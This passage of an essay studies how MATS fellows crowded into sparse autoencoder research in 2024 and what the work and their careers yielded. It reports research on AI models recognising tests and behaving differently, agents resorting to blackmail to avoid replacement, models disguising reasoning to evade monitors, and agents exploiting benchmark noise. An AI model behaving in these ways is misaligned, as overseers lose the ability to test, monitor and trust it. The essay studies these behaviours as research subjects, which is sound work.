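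MATS admits a small and unusually well-prepared fraction of its applicants, so the share of its projects that used SAEs may not hold for SPAR or for hackathons. Hackathon entries would be closer to true first projects, but Charbel-Raphaël's attendance figures for Apart's events are broken down by research area, so they don't show what share of entries used SAEs. A count by method would also have to account for each event's theme. If many teams at Apart's event with Goodfire used SAEs, the most likely reason would be that the organizers had given them Goodfire's SAE tools.

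### Three mentors and most of the SAE projects

Fourteen of the 16 fellows co-wrote an SAE paper with at least one of three mentors: Nanda, his Google DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy, and Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo Research. MATS had 40 mentors that summer. If the fellows had chosen SAEs independently or just copied one another, they would probably have been spread across many more mentors.

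The available tools only partly explain why fellows chose SAEs. Gemma Scope came out well into the 10-week research phase, so most fellows must have settled on SAEs before they could download it. They did have trained dictionaries for GPT-2, as well as SAELens, whose co-author Joseph Bloom had been a fellow in the winter cohort.

This pattern fits the view that programs and their mentors decide the mix. It doesn't rule out herding among applicants, who knew what these mentors worked on and may have applied for that reason. The mentors may have been following a crowd too. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs. For the first half of the year they tried to improve what he called "pretty mediocre metrics", and he doesn't think he learned much from it. Wentworth's account of researchers drifting toward problems where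 they can see progress fits this period quite well, but here senior researchers drifted and the fellows adopted their choice of problem.

### How Nanda's topics changed

Nanda's stream is the clearest case of a mentor changing direction, because he tells applicants in some detail what he wants.

| When | What he wanted from applicants or his team | Place of SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds before 2025 | Mostly SAE projects | The main subject |
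| Early 2025 | Six areas, beginning with models that reason at length | One area of six |
| August 2025 | High-level properties of models, and practical uses of interpretability | A tool to use when simpler ones fail |
| December 2025 | Work tied to a measurable task that matters for safety | Good for suggesting hypotheses |
| 2026 | Detecting deception, explaining worrying actions, stopping models from noticing tests | Not mentioned |

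Nanda's doubts were public before the year ended. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited workshop talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, he set out to assess the past year's evidence and the method's biggest problems (Nanda, 2024).

Nanda told applicants for summer 2025, who had until February 28 to apply, that his earlier rounds had been predominantly about SAEs. He said he was now less excited about the method and that it was "unlikely to be a silver bullet". He would still supervise SAE projects, but he mostly wanted ones that tested whether the method worked or tried to fix it. One of his worries was that the standard automated scores for labels are high even when the SAE is trained on a network with random weights. Weeks later, his team announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority, so his applicants had an early warning that most newcomers lacked.

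Some of the new areas kept part of the old method. In model diffing, researchers compare a model before and after further training to find out what changed. One technique he suggested, the crosscoder, is essentially an SAE trained on the activations of both versions at once. A newcomer could therefore leave SAEs for model diffing and still spend most of her time balancing accuracy against sparsity.

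By August 2025 he was fairly pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering a model, the goal that had made a complete dictionary of features attractive. He preferred what he called model biology, which studies a model's high-level traits, and applied interpretability, which puts interpretability techniques to practical use. He still welcomed basic science but held it to a higher standard.

In the December talk, Nanda gave his reasons for what he now called a pragmatic approach. One was a case from Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seemed perfectly aligned in testing because it could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference while the model ran could make it behave as if nobody were testing it. Nanda was struck that the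 technique was so crude, and that a year earlier no model had existed on which anyone could study the problem. His team now starts with a problem that matters for advanced AI and looks for a task on today's models that stands in for it. They may follow their curiosity for about two weeks before they have to show that it has led to something useful.

In summer 2025, Nanda's eight fellows worked in pairs on four subjects. The posters MATS lists for them cover which sentences in a model's written reasoning matter most, emergent misalignment (where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely), suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, and SAEs. The SAE pair used them to analyze collections of text, for example to find how two datasets differ. In the summer 2024 list, five of the seven papers Nanda co-wrote were about SAEs. The 2025 fellows spread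 out, but stayed within the areas he had named in his call for applications.

According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey's stream has instead moved to parameter decomposition, which breaks down a network's weights rather than its activations. He developed it with colleagues in response to problems with SAEs and related methods. He says he won't assign directions, but he wants every project to be at least informed by the new method. His fellows have therefore moved together from a method that many groups had tested to one that his team invented. This is riskier for each of them, because the new method may fail, but it makes the wider field more varied.

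### What newcomers studied in summer 2025

The summer 2025 posters from the rest of MATS can be sorted by the subjects that seemed most likely to replace SAEs. A poster can count under more than one subject.

| Subject | Posters (of 63) | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason in text before answering | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Auditing models for hidden or unwanted behavior | 4 | 4 | 2 |
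| Awareness of being tested | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model diffing, by name | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As many fellows worked on reasoning models in 2025 as on SAEs in 2024, but the two groups were quite different. The ten reasoning projects had ten different mentors, came from three research tracks, and shared no method. Some fellows trained models and checked whether their reasoning became harder to monitor, some tested whether a model can control or disguise what it writes, and others looked for the parts of a network responsible for reasoning.

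A single bad result could not have damaged all ten projects. If researchers found that models routinely hide their real reasoning, the projects on disguised reasoning would become more important, while those that rely on written reasoning as a guide to the model's behavior would lose much of their value. In 2024, by contrast, the seven papers about improving or evaluating SAEs all depended on people continuing to use SAEs.

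The ten mentors also had a common reason to choose the subject, apart from copying one another. Developers had recently begun releasing models that reason at length, and by early 2025 there were open versions small enough for a newcomer to run, with about 1.5 billion parameters. Nanda pointed to these small models when he put reasoning first in his call, and he stressed how little anyone understood about them. The mentors would probably have chosen the subject even if they had never spoken to one another. The posters can't rule out copying, since mentors in a small field do talk, but a new kind of model is a better reason to change subject than a colleague's choice.

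The method that came closest to replacing SAEs was much simpler: finding or using a single direction in a model's activations or weights. At least five of the 63 posters, across three tracks, involve such a direction, for example one that makes a model refer to itself more often or one that controls its willingness to play a role. Single-direction methods and linear probes had done well against SAEs in practical tests. Five posters is only 8% of the total, so the fellows were less concentrated on any one method than the year before.

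Fellows could crowd into auditing next, because they have started building tools for it. One summer 2025 fellow presented Petri, an AI agent that tests a model for a suspected kind of misbehavior in 10 to 20 minutes. Building such an evaluation by hand had taken researchers weeks. Another fellow, with the same mentor, presented Bloom, open-source software that generates these evaluations automatically. With these tools, a beginner can get a first result about as quickly as with Neuronpedia in 2024, and doesn't need access to the model's internals. MATS held a symposium for its 87 winter fellows in March, and two of the talks it highlighted were about uncovering hidden behaviors and misaligned models (MATS, 2026). Two talks are far too few to show that fellows are crowding into auditing. Counting the winter posters on auditing, by the same rule used for SAEs, would be a better test.

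At least two of the 16 SAE fellows from 2024 later worked on other subjects. Adam Karvonen, who had worked on ways to evaluate SAEs, returned in summer 2025 with a different mentor to train models to report on their own internal states. Benjamin Wright, who had co-written a paper that used chess and Othello models to test SAEs, later worked on a study of whether AI agents would blackmail people to avoid being replaced.

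### The people who stayed with SAEs

Researchers outside MATS's summer cohorts did not abandon the method. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a 2025 review of the field, estimates that 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on SAEs and related methods. That is at least as high as Anthropic's 2024 estimate for all of mechanistic interpretability, although the review probably includes academics whom Anthropic would not have counted.

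The estimate may partly reflect work from the year before. The review lists 43 outputs for sparse coding, at least five of them papers by MATS's summer 2024 fellows. Nanda co-authored 12 of the 43, including critical ones, so one mentor's network accounts for more than a quarter of the list. The critiques in the same entry include a post titled "The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising".

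Extensions also kept some fellows working on SAEs after most people had moved on. Karvonen and Rager started building a set of tests for SAEs during the summer 2024 program, and other fellows joined them in the extension. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released the tests along with more than 200 trained SAEs of eight designs, so later newcomers had far more material to compare than the summer cohort did. MATS's research pages also include *SynthSAEBench*, which uses artificial data whose true features are known, so researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found them.

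One extension fellow from the winter 2024–25 cohort gave Claude a benchmark of this kind, told it to improve the SAE and left it running overnight. The score, which combines how many true features the SAE finds with how many false ones it reports, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. Slightly improving an SAE's score was a common beginner project in 2024. If a language model can now do much of that work overnight, a newcomer who wants to work on SAEs will learn more by choosing a question that has no benchmark yet.

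A project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which Anthropic described in June 2026, starts from such a question. Anthropic's researchers use SAEs to investigate conversations in which a model behaves worryingly. But an ordinary SAE analyzes one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations to read, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Kevin Der and his colleagues instead trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn, meaning everything the user or the assistant says before the other replies. They used a chat model with 7 billion parameters.

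In one example, the model answered a simple number puzzle wrongly. The strongest features from the ordinary SAE were about arithmetic and digits, while the strongest from the new SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. In a more general comparison, a language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones, which often contain exact words from the text. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

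## What the crowded projects produced

Some of the SAE papers by MATS fellows repeated one another or reported results that nobody needed, as expected if the last newcomers to join a popular method add nothing. But others helped persuade senior researchers to leave the method. Fellows proposed new SAE designs, built benchmarks to compare them and tested SAEs against simpler techniques. The tests against simpler techniques have held up best so far.

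### New designs

TopK, a common sparse autoencoder (SAE) design in 2024, kept the k most active dictionary items for each token and set the rest to zero, so it used as many items on a simple token as on a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed this rule by keeping the n × k most active items across a batch of n tokens. With k = 32 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the SAE keeps about 131,000 items in total, and it may use one on an easy token and more than 80 on a hard one. MATS's page on the paper lists Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask as fellows.

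At the same sparsity, BatchTopK rebuilt the activations of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK. Its advantage over JumpReLU, which learns a separate cutoff for each dictionary item, was less clear. When the rebuilt activations were put back into Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest of three settings. Its main practical advantage is that a researcher can choose the average number of active items directly, whereas JumpReLU takes several training runs to reach a target. The experiments did not test whether people found the items easier to understand.

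A later design, the Matryoshka SAE, corrects a specific fault called feature absorption. Suppose one dictionary item responds to female names and another only to "Lily". The sparsity penalty rewards using one item instead of two, so the general item learns to stay silent on "Lily", and anyone who relies on it will miss that name. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, prevented this by training a dictionary of 65,536 items as five nested dictionaries. The first m items have to rebuild the activation on their own, for five values of m, and the loss adds up the errors:

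L = Σₘ ‖z − ẑₘ‖₂² + α · L_aux, with m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

ẑₘ is the reconstruction from the first m items, and L_aux is a small term that keeps items from going permanently unused. The early items cannot leave gaps for later ones to fill, because they must also give a good reconstruction on their own.

With an average of 40 active items per token, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. But they explained less of the variance in the activations than BatchTopK (70% versus 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Two of the four authors, Bussmann and Adam Karvonen, had been MATS fellows.

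The designs did overlap. Researchers released seven between April and December 2024. JumpReLU and BatchTopK came out on the same day in July, and a design by Karvonen and other fellows followed 12 days later. If Bussmann and Leask had not worked on BatchTopK that summer, other researchers would still have had JumpReLU and would mostly have lost some convenience. The Matryoshka SAE is harder to dismiss because it greatly reduced a fault that the other designs shared.

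### Benchmarks for comparing the designs

With so many designs, researchers needed a better way to compare them than reconstruction error and sparsity. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced two new metrics. MATS's page on the paper lists Karvonen and Can Rager as MATS fellows, and they wrote it with Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda.

The spurious correlation removal (SCR) metric starts with a deliberately biased classifier. It might learn to tell nurses from doctors using examples where every nurse is a woman and every doctor is a man, so that it partly detects gender. The researchers switch off the SAE's dictionary items most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. If the SAE has separated gender from profession, switching off a few items should be enough to remove the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether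 switching off the items for one profession makes only that profession harder to detect. The team wanted to measure progress on SAEs and did not claim a better way to remove concepts.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined both metrics with six others and found that a design's gains on the usual measures did not reliably carry over to the rest. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately but suffered more from absorption, though absorption increased only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Simpler baselines also beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. These findings count against much of the design work of 2024, some of it by the same researchers, because most new designs had been competing on reconstruction.

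### SAE probes against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of SAEs against simpler techniques. MATS's page on the paper lists Joshua Engels as the MATS fellow. He and Subhash Kantamneni, both of MIT, led the project, and Nanda was the senior author. Engels had already published on SAEs in 2024, so this was not a beginner's first project.

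The team chose probing because people use it in practice and because SAEs had a plausible advantage there. An ordinary probe can combine all the numbers in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns when its training data is poor. A probe that uses only a few meaningful dictionary items has less room to do so.

They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text and trained five standard kinds of classifier on these activations, ranging from logistic regression (a linear probe) to small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they ran each activation through a Gemma Scope SAE, picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those features alone.

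A researcher who tries many SAEs will find one that beats the baseline on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the team imagined a practitioner who picks a method for each dataset using validation data and only then looks at the test score. They asked whether adding SAE probes to her options would improve her test scores. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5.

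With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average score fell slightly. The team had expected little benefit in this setting and then tested four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Practitioner with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
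| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Practitioner with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts translated or altered, 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

At least one of the covariate shift results has a clear cause. A dictionary item that a language model had labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the item did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for English text but did not indicate this limit.

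SAE probes still had the advantage that a person can interpret the features they rely on. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. Another feature, which separated AI-written from human-written text, responded mostly to periods, because the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a period and the human ones in a space. The team could also find both problems with ordinary logistic regression, though the grammar feature classified the mislabeled sentences considerably better than the ordinary probe did.

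Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Anthropic had earlier found SAE probes slightly ahead. Anthropic had used each SAE feature's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity at the last token. When the team did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built an ordinary probe that could also draw on the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7%. Without that last comparison, they could have published a fairly encouraging result for SAE probes.

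Finally, they compared eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of design work had produced no clear gain on this task. However, probing is only one use of SAEs, and the team presented the paper as a single data point.

### Google DeepMind's test

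Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on a similar question at about the same time. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks, to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the probes on 3,850 other examples, which came from different datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the new data, with an AUC above 0.999. Probes that used a single dictionary item did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations. Probes with five or more items nearly matched the linear probe on familiar data but generalized less well to the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When the team fitted an ordinary probe to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the score on new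 data fell by about 0.05.

SAEs did help the team clean their data. A feature that responded to question marks led them to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed such clues before the main comparison, and so gave up some of the advantage SAEs might have had.

The team found these results disheartening but would not have changed direction because of them alone. They also cited the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, another paper from MATS's summer 2024 cohort on removing knowledge from models, and the Stanford group's negative results on steering. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers would not have so much trouble finding practical tasks where SAEs beat the alternatives. They concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

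Fellows who joined the crowd found evidence against its method, and a leading team changed its plans partly because of that evidence. This fits poorly with a simple herding explanation, since people who join a cascade add no information about whether the crowd is right. The duplicated work was also useful, because several negative results on different tasks persuaded the team when one would not have.

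But the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the probing paper and the DeepMind post. The fellows' designs had grown out of their mentors' enthusiasm, and their criticism may also have come from their mentors.

Marks, who had helped write the concept-erasure metrics, objected that probing was a poor test because even a perfect SAE might not make better probes than the raw activations. He thought the results reflected the limits of interpretability in general more than those of SAEs, and that a fairer test would let a person read the items and discard the irrelevant ones. The DeepMind team admitted that they had become less sure whether an ideal SAE should outperform the raw activations. The negative results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs as classifiers and weaker evidence that SAEs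 fail to find real features.

### Results that later checks weakened

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), also supported by MATS, has since audited six of the measures in SAEBench and recommended that researchers stop using two of them, SCR and TPP. Chanin built artificial data with known features and an ideal SAE that recovered them exactly. At its standard setting, SCR gave the ideal SAE a lower score than 11 of 35 ordinary trained ones. TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no relation to how well an SAE recovered the true features. On a real model, both metrics could fall during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

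The audit removes part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because Bussmann and colleagues had cited the SAEs' lead on SCR and TPP as a sign that they separated concepts better. It does not affect the absorption result, since Chanin did not examine that metric.

Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different SAE scored best in each of the three runs. Papers on new designs usually claim similarly small improvements, so some of the reported gains were probably noise.

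The probing paper was meant to test whether SAEs were useful, but it also gave researchers a tool for improving them. The most reliable measure that Chanin tested uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected for that paper, whereas SAEBench's original probing test used five.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose dictionary directions or activity patterns were fixed at random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a model's behavior. A newcomer who reported an interpretability score of 0.90 in 2024 could easily have taken it as evidence that the SAE had learned meaningful features, though a partly random SAE could score almost as high.

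### The case that the reaction went too far

The interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks people have become too pessimistic about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he partly attributes the boom to Nanda's charisma and the number of young people Nanda was mentoring, and he admits that SAEs did not help his own research. But he considers them the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, which he thinks is necessary for fully understanding such models.

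His evidence is that many dictionary items are interpretable and some predict simple concepts well. SAEs also remain usable when incomplete. A researcher tracing how a model reaches an answer can add an "error" term for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If that term turns out to matter, she knows the SAE has missed something.

Garriga-Alonso proposes that researchers try many engineering ideas, such as using earlier tokens to choose which items are active. That is a reasonable plan if the remaining faults are fixable, as absorption seems to have been. But it would produce more variants like those newcomers made in 2024. Chanin's audit suggests that researchers could not reliably tell which of these variants were improvements, so they would need better measures first.

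A more specific defense distinguishes two uses of SAEs. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on concepts that researchers already know, such as harmful requests, which a researcher can train a probe to detect. They argue that SAEs are especially good at suggesting concepts that nobody had thought of, such as a new source of bias in a model's outputs or a new predictor of patients' health. They say the negative results come from tasks that use known concepts and the positive results from tasks that look for new ones.

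The distinction explains much of the record, including how the DeepMind team found the question marks, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are better than the alternatives at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the problems in their datasets with ordinary probes. Marks mentioned that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in an exercise where researchers looked for a model's hidden objective. Discovery is also harder to score than probing, so a newcomer can more easily mistake an interesting list of items for a result. A useful project would give two groups the same puzzling model, let only one use an SAE, and count what each group found.

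### Handing the work to Claude

Projects with good tools and a numerical score are the easiest for a beginner and, for the same reasons, the easiest to give to an AI agent. The overnight experiment in which Claude improved an SAE's benchmark score is one example.

Other researchers were skeptical. One had used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, to automate research on probes, and had found that much of the early improvement came from random variation. He expected many gains from automated research to be noise, because an AI system can try far more ideas than a person can. He added that SAE researchers in 2024 already knew older algorithms like those Claude's experiment had revived. The researcher who ran that experiment agreed that much of the improvement could be noise and warned that it might not carry over to real language models. He still thought such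 experiments were worthwhile if one in ten produced a real insight.

When Chanin ran one of SAEBench's probing tests repeatedly on the same SAE, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.009. If an agent tries 100 equally good variants and scores each once, the best will appear about 0.023 better than the average by luck alone. That is most of the 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues found between trained and partly random SAEs on their probing test. A person who tries five variants will see a lucky gain of about 0.010. Scoring the winner again on fresh data would show how much of its lead was luck, but an agent that can see those scores will eventually learn to exploit them too.

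An agent could also run most of the experiments in the probing paper. But the paper's main result came from two people who doubted their own rise to 19.6% and built a stronger baseline to test it. An agent told only to raise the SAE's score would have no reason to build that baseline.

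## What a first project on a fading method does to a career

Critics of clustering worry that when many newcomers learn the same method, their careers could all suffer together if it fades. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good test, because interest in them fell in 2025 while many of the people who had trained on them in 2024 were still looking for a permanent position. Little is known about those people, so it helps to first work out how large the danger could be.

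### Fifty newcomers and five methods

Suppose 50 newcomers each choose a method for a first project, and each method has a 50% chance of failing and stranding the people who chose it. On average, 25 newcomers are stranded whether they all choose the same method or spread evenly over five methods that fail independently. But the chance that all 50 are stranded is 50% if they choose the same method and about 3% (0.5⁵) if they spread out.

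A newcomer's method has the same 50% chance of fading whether or not other newcomers choose it. Clustering hurts her only if it matters how many others are stranded with her, and it probably does, because they will all apply for the same jobs. Suppose there are 50 newcomers and the rest of the field has room for 20 stranded people. If all 50 chose one method, then half the time 30 of them would be left without a place, an average of 15. If they spread evenly over five methods, the average would be about 7, and her chance of ending up without a place would fall from 30% to 14%.

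The 3% is too low if the five methods are related, as SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders are. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a shared flaw makes all five methods fail, and each method's separate risk is lower, so its overall chance of failure is still one half. The chance that all 50 are stranded is then about 21%.

We have assumed so far that a stranded newcomer loses everything she learned. Defenders of clustering reply that most of the skills carry over. If a share c of her training is still useful, she loses only 1 − c of it. In the table, each newcomer spent nine months on the method, about the length of a MATS research phase and a six-month extension.

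| Share that carries over | Loss per stranded newcomer | Average loss, all 50 together | Loss if all 50 are stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 months | 225 months | 450 months |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 112.5 months | 225 months |
| 80% | 1.8 months | 45 months | 90 months |

If 80% of people's skills carry over, everyone is stranded together just as often, but the group loses less than half as much in the worst case as it loses on average when nothing carries over. People with more general skills can also apply for more other jobs. If the field had room for 40 of them instead of 20, the average number without a place would fall to 5 if they all worked on one method and to 0.3 if they spread across five.

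The average loss is the same whether newcomers cluster or spread out. So if they learn even slightly faster on a popular method, clustering is better on average, unless competition for jobs cancels the gain. But clustering also makes the group's outcome much worse when the method fails.

Methods also rarely fail outright. In June 2026 Anthropic still described SAEs as "a valuable tool" whose features can help monitor other conversations. An SAE specialist still had possible employers in 2026, though fewer than she might have hoped for in 2024.

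### What MATS alumni report

The best data on outcomes come from MATS. According to its home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021, and 80% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS doesn't explain there how it calculated the 80% or break it down by subject, so the figure can't show whether people who worked on a fading method did worse.

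MATS looked more closely at the 36 fellows who continued their projects in an extension from April to July 2024. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of them answered a survey or gave an interview. Eleven (61%) worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work and three were unemployed. Six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs. MATS reports the share working at safety organizations as 6% in one place and about 17% in another. The higher figure, three people, makes the categories add up to 18.

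Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a company, though not on safety.

The answers date from December 2024, when SAEs were still popular, and only about a tenth of the winter cohort had worked on them. The decline of SAEs is therefore unlikely to explain the three cases of unemployment. MATS pointed to a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and gaps in skill or experience. Near the end of the extension, it had asked 16 fellows what worried them, and most mentioned their technical readiness, the shortage of jobs and their direction, including which research agendas were most promising.

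In the third quarter of 2025, after the Google DeepMind team had published its negative results, MATS surveyed alumni from all its cohorts and received 123 responses. An unsigned analysis, from the same set as the summer 2026 stream counts, covers the 106 respondents whose latest cohort was summer 2023 or later. The survey was voluntary, and the author warns that engaged and successful people are heavily overrepresented. The table below combines each cohort with its extension.

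| Latest cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Paper at a top conference | At an AI safety organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% | 43% | 100% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% | 93% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% | 97% |

The author's commentary conflicts with the results in places. It gives the share at AI safety organizations as 50–80% or more, but every group in the author's table is at 83% or higher. The figures above come from the table because it is closer to the answers.

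The survey table has problems too. It lists 81% of respondents at leading AI companies, including all 18 people from the summer 2025 extension. It also lists 94% of those 18 at safety organizations. Few people hold both kinds of job at once, and the summer 2025 fellows had barely finished the main program. Some respondents may have counted their mentor's employer, or MATS itself. The safety organization column is therefore a poor measure of who has found a permanent job.

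The summer 2024 cohort included the most SAE fellows and looks no worse than the others. All 23 respondents reported a safety organization, and a larger share had papers at top conferences than in the following winter's cohort, although they had also had more time to write them. But the 23 are only about a quarter of the cohort, and the analysis counts anyone who returned for a later cohort under the later one. If 18% of the respondents had worked on SAEs, as in the whole cohort, that would be four people, and the analysis doesn't identify them. Only a very large difference between SAE fellows and the rest would show up.

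The alumni's explanations of how MATS helped them are more useful. They mentioned increased research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times, a mentor's reference 21 times and one-to-one support from staff 13 times. Skill was the most common single answer, but the commentary claims that alumni named it less often than connections and credentials. This is true only if the résumé, connections and reference count as one category, which has 75 of the 126 mentions.

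Those three benefits should survive a change of method better than technical skill does. A paper on SAEs still shows that its author can finish a paper, and a mentor who has given up SAEs can still recommend her. The evidence for these benefits is people's own impressions of what helped them, but it suggests that a fellow's first method matters less to her career than the calculation assumes.

### Four people who worked on sparse autoencoders

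Joseph Bloom's path is the easiest to follow because he reported to his funders publicly. He had studied computational biology and worked for two years as a data scientist. His first alignment project was on decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions from recordings of earlier behavior. Donors on the funding site Manifund gave him about $51,000 for it.

After several months, Bloom reported that the work had gone more slowly than he expected and that other people's progress might have made parts of it redundant. He had bet heavily that interpretability would be harder in language models than it turned out to be. Some researchers thought his slow progress meant he should change direction. He asked his two main funders and Nanda, his mentor at MATS, whether he could move to SAEs, and they agreed. His stalled project was an unpopular one, and moving to a popular method helped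 him recover.

Bloom's work on SAEs then advanced his career considerably. He released trained dictionaries for GPT-2 and co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools and was the only new organization to come out of MATS's 2024 extension. According to MATS, he also mentored the LASR team that wrote *A is for Absorption*. By April 2025, he was running the White Box Evaluations team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which he described as primarily a mechanistic interpretability team. He now runs the institute's work on model transparency, which covers monitoring, auditing and detecting scheming, and he has advertised for researchers and engineers to join him.

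Adam Karvonen, who worked on SAEBench, started further from the field. He programmed machine tools and industrial robots, then earned a computer science degree in 2023 and became a research engineer. Before joining MATS in April 2024, he had trained a small model to play chess and improved its play by editing its activations, so SAEs were not his first project either. His SAE work led to papers at major conferences and a one-year grant. He also used SAEs to stop a startup's model from producing unwanted code, and by his own account they clearly beat the baseline methods.

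In summer 2025 Karvonen changed mentor and method. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models, which they call activation oracles, to take a model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Two newer MATS fellows then took up the method. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, changed the training so the oracles would give fewer invented or vague answers, but found only marginal gains in capability.

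Karvonen kept his engineering skills and many of his contacts when he changed methods. He still studies activations, and his co-authors on the first oracle paper include Marks and Subhash Kantamneni, who had both published on SAEs.

The career of Can Rager, who built SAEBench with Karvonen, is harder to trace. His MATS page lists him as independent but still describes him as developing the benchmark, which came out in 2025, so it doesn't show what he did next.

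Matthew Clarke made the biggest change of field in the group, moving from cancer research at University College London to a fellowship on SAEs in June 2024, with Bloom as his mentor. He kept a visiting position at the cancer institute, which he could fall back on if SAE research failed. His page still lists the fellowship as current, so it doesn't show whether he needed the visiting position.

These four people are not a representative sample. They are easy to find because they published, built tools that others use, or keep a page about their research. Someone who trained SAEs in 2024, failed to find a job in the field and went back to ordinary software work would have little reason to keep such a page and would be less likely to answer a survey of alumni. To find people like that, MATS would have to contact everyone in the summer 2024 cohort, including the 40 or so who don't appear on its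 list of papers. It could then compare those who worked on SAEs with those who didn't.

### Changes of direction in other sciences

Studies of other sciences have far larger samples. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) analyzed millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact the new work has. The penalty applied across fields and career stages, including early careers. It also appeared in COVID-19 research, which drew in many scientists from other subjects.

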